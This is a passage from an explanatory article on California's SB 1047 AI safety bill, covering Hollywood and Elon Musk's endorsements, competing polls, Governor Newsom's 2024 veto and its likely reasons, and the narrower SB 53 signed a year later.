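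Gordon-Levitt was much less forgiving. He had criticized the veto in an article with Ruffalo, and in October 2025 he attacked Newsom again, this time over AI companions, chatbots that act as a user's friend or partner. Newsom had signed one bill meant to protect children from them and vetoed a stricter one. In a video quoted by mxdwn, Gordon-Levitt called the new law a "do-nothing bill" full of loopholes and said Newsom had been "too scared" to sign the stricter one. The same month, he signed a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement went far beyond SB 1047, which would not have banned developing any kind of AI in advance.

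He also helped found the Creators Coalition on AI with the filmmakers Daniel Kwan and Sian Heder, the producer Jonathan Wang and the actor Natasha Lyonne. The group wants the entertainment industry to agree on principles for using AI responsibly. In a statement quoted in Movieguide's *Who’s Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?*, it said its program was "not a full rejection of AI" and that the technology and creative industries could flourish together, though this would not "happen by default".

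## How the new supporters affected the debate and Newsom's decision

Some of the bill's supporters thought Musk and Hollywood had changed how people argued about it. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that opponents in Silicon Valley had tried to present SB 1047 as "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress". Musk, a Trump supporter, did not fit that description, and Alexander called him "the perfect person to puncture this objection".

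Hollywood supposedly turned a dispute among technologists into one between the public and a few rich companies. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel for the Center for AI Safety, said the fight had begun within the tech world but that by the end "that's not all this was", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a Politico report by Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte. But the sponsors were attacking Big Tech before any actor joined them, so the artists mostly brought fame to an existing message. Alexander valued Musk's support because it made the bill look less like a Democratic project. The artists worked against that effect by appealing to Newsom as his own voters.

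Reporters noticed the odd mixture of supporters but mostly just listed them. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) named Musk, SAG-AFTRA and Anthropic in one sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* listed Musk with the Center for AI Safety, AI researchers and the newspaper's own editorial board. Both reports described the debate as one about safety and innovation. Lovely presented it as a contest between two industries, writing that Hollywood was "squaring off against Silicon Valley".

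Accounts of the debate as the public against the companies were more common in opinion pieces after the veto, such as Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. In a Guardian article, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke of "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street".

The opponents hardly changed their arguments. On 22 August, before Musk's post, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature, would duplicate federal work and would hold back American AI. The day after the post, eight organizations signed a letter objecting that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, that the harms it aimed to prevent were "entirely theoretical", and that it would push California toward European-style regulation (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor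 Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). They did not mention Musk, but they may have drafted the letter before he posted. While Newsom was deciding, the AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, said that the concerns it had raised in May "remain".

Alexander doubted that endorsements changed opponents' minds. He noted that opponents had kept alleging a plot by big AI companies even after OpenAI, Meta and Google came out against the bill.

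### What the polls found

Most Californians surveyed in early polls supported the bill well before Musk did. The 77 percent figure that the artists quoted to Newsom came from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which interviewed 800 likely voters in May. The pollsters gave no arguments against the proposal, which they described as requiring companies to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons.

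In August the California Chamber of Commerce publicized a poll with nearly the opposite result. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. His firm, Bold Decision, had told them that the bill would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". In an earlier question, the firm had told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The poll is weak evidence of what voters thought of the bill that reached Newsom, because small startups fell well below the bill's thresholds and Wiener dropped the proposed agency three days after the poll ended.

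In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI, 2024), a think tank that favors regulation, presented voters with arguments from both sides in a poll on the bill. It told them that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering" and expected the bill to create needless red tape. AIPI's *New Poll* reported 59 percent in favor and 20 percent against, with slightly higher support among people who worked in tech.

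Critics still objected to the wording of AIPI's polls, so its director, Daniel Colson, wrote the next one with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The blogger TheZvi pointed out that this was almost the same as AIPI's earlier result. The bill's lead had fallen from 39 points to 37, although Musk and SAG-AFTRA had endorsed it in the meantime. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that either endorsement won over many voters.

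In another question in the joint poll, Colson and Ball told voters that the bill's supporters included Musk, Hinton, Bengio, most of the legislature and the Service Employees International Union, and that its critics included Pelosi, London Breed and many startups. The supporters' side won 48 percent and the critics' side 33 percent. Compared with the first question, support fell 18 points among Democrats, to 50 percent, and 6 points among Republicans, to 47 percent. Musk's name may have put off Democrats and reassured Republicans, but Pelosi's name on the other side could have had the same effect. The two questions also gave different arguments, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one person.

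A national poll that month found the highest support. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found that 78 percent of 1,136 registered voters supported the bill and 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign it, though the second question had no "unsure" option. The wording was close to the May survey's and again left out the opponents' case. Economic Security Project Action, which described itself as a co-sponsor of the bill, said in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047 and AI* (2024) that it had commissioned the poll.

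All of these polls came before the artists' letter. They show that the bill was popular when pollsters explained it reasonably fairly, but TheZvi, who supported the bill, accepted that most voters had probably not thought about it much. Newsom had less to fear from those voters than from people who would remember the veto.

### Newsom's doubts

Newsom discussed SB 1047 at length on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Musk had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier and SAG-AFTRA about a week earlier; the artists' letter came a week later. Newsom largely made the opponents' arguments. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* that he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said that California dominated AI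 and that he did not want to lose that, and asked which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical.

Newsom signed other AI bills the same day, including the two replica laws. On stage with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and a close friend, he signed laws against election deepfakes and called the day's bills "surgical", in contrast to SB 1047. According to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, he said that a misleading imitation of Kamala Harris on X, which Musk had encouraged, had prompted him to sign the deepfake laws. Musk was therefore poorly placed to persuade Newsom.

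But Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times just before going on stage that he had not made up his mind. He had been listening to two AI experts argue about the bill backstage, and said his decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*). If he meant that, the artists could still have influenced him. The bill would also become law unless he vetoed it by the deadline.

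Bettors took Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce as a bad sign for the bill. Its chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent that day, TheZvi reported. Alexander wrote that its chances on prediction markets were 33 percent the day before the veto. Traders may have become slightly more hopeful after the artists' letter, although the two figures may come from different markets. Ball thought that few people were trading and that Newsom's remarks had already made the veto obvious.

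### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 regulated models according to how much computing they took to train and what that cost. He thought the law should instead consider a system's actual risks, including whether someone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

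Newsom's concern about small models was reasonable, because the law would have excluded dangerous models that cost less than $100 million to train. TheZvi quoted the AI researcher Ashwinee Panda, who called this part of the veto message "remarkably prescient" because developers were learning to distill the abilities of large models into small ones.

Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models was odd, because twelve days earlier he had worried that it would discourage open-source developers, and covering small models would have discouraged more of them. In his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener complained that the governor had said both that the bill "doesn't go far enough" and that it went too far. He added that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

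Regulating how AI is used also does little about deliberate attacks, which were much of the reason for SB 1047. Alexander asked whether anyone expected terrorists to obey California's rules on AI use if they adapted one of Meta's open models to build a weapon.

Newsom did not mention Musk, SAG-AFTRA or the artists. He agreed with the artists that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. These included the replica laws, but the artists had asked for more.

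### Explanations for the veto

Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation, but his record gives some support to the broader claim that he vetoed the bill on its merits. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in self-driving trucks, and the second time he also stressed California's leadership in innovation. He did not always side with the industry. That year he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, despite objections from the Chamber of Progress. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, saw the veto as caution about a new technology.

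Many supporters instead blamed lobbying and donors, and part of the evidence for this is public. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen tech executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, including Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill. Alexander put Conway's contribution at $200,000, about six times what J.J. Abrams gave Newsom's 2022 campaign.

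It is less clear what Conway said to Newsom about the bill. Alexander wrote that Conway "apparently" lobbied against it, and Transformer wrote that he "reportedly lobbied hard", but neither named a source. White and Korte quoted named people on the political pressure. One of them, Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition from an industry that has such a large effect on the state's income tax revenue. That incentive would have existed without any lobbying by Conway.

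Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, thought Newsom's national ambitions mattered too. She told White and Korte that angering tech donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. This is an informed guess from someone close to the losing side. It also leaves out Hollywood, which a Democratic presidential candidate would not want to anger either, although nothing in the artists' letter suggested that its signers would stop supporting him.

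Lovely's anonymous contact suspected that Newsom signed the replica laws as political cover. Newsom did use those laws to defend himself afterward. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) listed them in its announcement of the veto, and his spokesperson, Bob Salladay, cited them when Politico asked about it. But this does not show that he signed them for that purpose. The union wanted them and few legislators objected, so he had good reasons to sign them anyway.

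None of the people quoted by name in these accounts said that Musk or the actors had come close to changing Newsom's mind. The endorsements may have made the veto more awkward for him. On the day of the veto, he announced that Fei-Fei Li and other academics would help the state develop "guardrails" for AI, and he promised to work with the legislature on a new bill. The Los Angeles Times wrote that he was perhaps anticipating criticism, but he would have faced plenty from scientists and legislators even without Hollywood's involvement.

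### The argument over allies

Wiener said in his statement on the veto that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally and that leaders "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" had spoken up. He did not mention Musk. SAG-AFTRA said people were already experiencing the dangers of AI and called regulation urgent.

Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt responded more angrily in a TIME article, *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*. They told readers to "follow the money" and accused Newsom of repeating lobbyists' concerns about innovation. They compared AI companies to chemical manufacturers that had resisted rules on PFAS, long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals". Much as Alexander had, they cited Musk as a supporter of the bill "who usually opposes regulation". They also wrote, unfairly, that Newsom had denied that the harms were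 based in "science and fact". He had used those words about the methods for managing risk and had accepted that the danger was real. They ended by promising to "fight in greater numbers" next time.

Some people in AI safety wondered whether to make the alliance permanent. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about catastrophic risk should join a "popular front". It would campaign for one large bill combining SB 1047 with rules to address union and actor concerns, disinformation and other present harms.

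Ball warned against this in Hyperdimensional. He thought the AI safety movement was generally friendly to technology and would become "just another generic left-wing cause" if it joined people who simply disliked AI. He proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and seeking agreement on each. The economist Samuel Hammond thought the bill's opponents faced the greater risk, because they would regret rejecting a narrow bill when the next one turned out to be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell".

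Alexander replied that allies don't have to agree on everything. He had expected the left to reject people like him, but socialist magazines had covered the bill fairly, and he thought that opposing large tech companies had earned his side some trust. He was also skeptical of Ball's offer, because he thought Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 a great deal and the industry had ignored the concessions. He argued that Ball needed to show that some opponents would accept a weaker version. The demand was reasonable, and the next year's bill partly met it.

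### SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, was much closer to Ball's proposal than to Wiblin's. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with some redactions, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who reveal serious dangers and revives the plan for CalCompute. It does not address digital replicas, jobs or disinformation.

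It was also weaker than SB 1047. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, and the law does not bar them from releasing a dangerous model. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been at least ten times higher.

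Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, yet SB 53 focuses on the largest companies and their most advanced models. This suggests that size was not his main objection. SB 53's lighter duties and lack of new liability probably mattered more, as did its use of work by experts he had chosen.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 with a new partner, the Secure AI Project. This time Anthropic supported the bill outright, as did labor and civil society groups. After the legislature passed it, Wiener's office published statements from eight supporters, who were mostly computer scientists, researchers and technology executives and included no performers.

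After the veto, Dan Hendrycks said the "key lesson" of 2024 was that some companies' calls for responsible AI were only public relations. Wiener seems to have drawn a more practical lesson. He complained in 2024 that Newsom's office offered its criticisms too late, and he based his 2025 bill on recommendations from the governor's own working group. He told Politico after the 2024 veto that SB 1047's failure would be "a win in the long run" if it led to a productive conversation and "actual, tangible policy".
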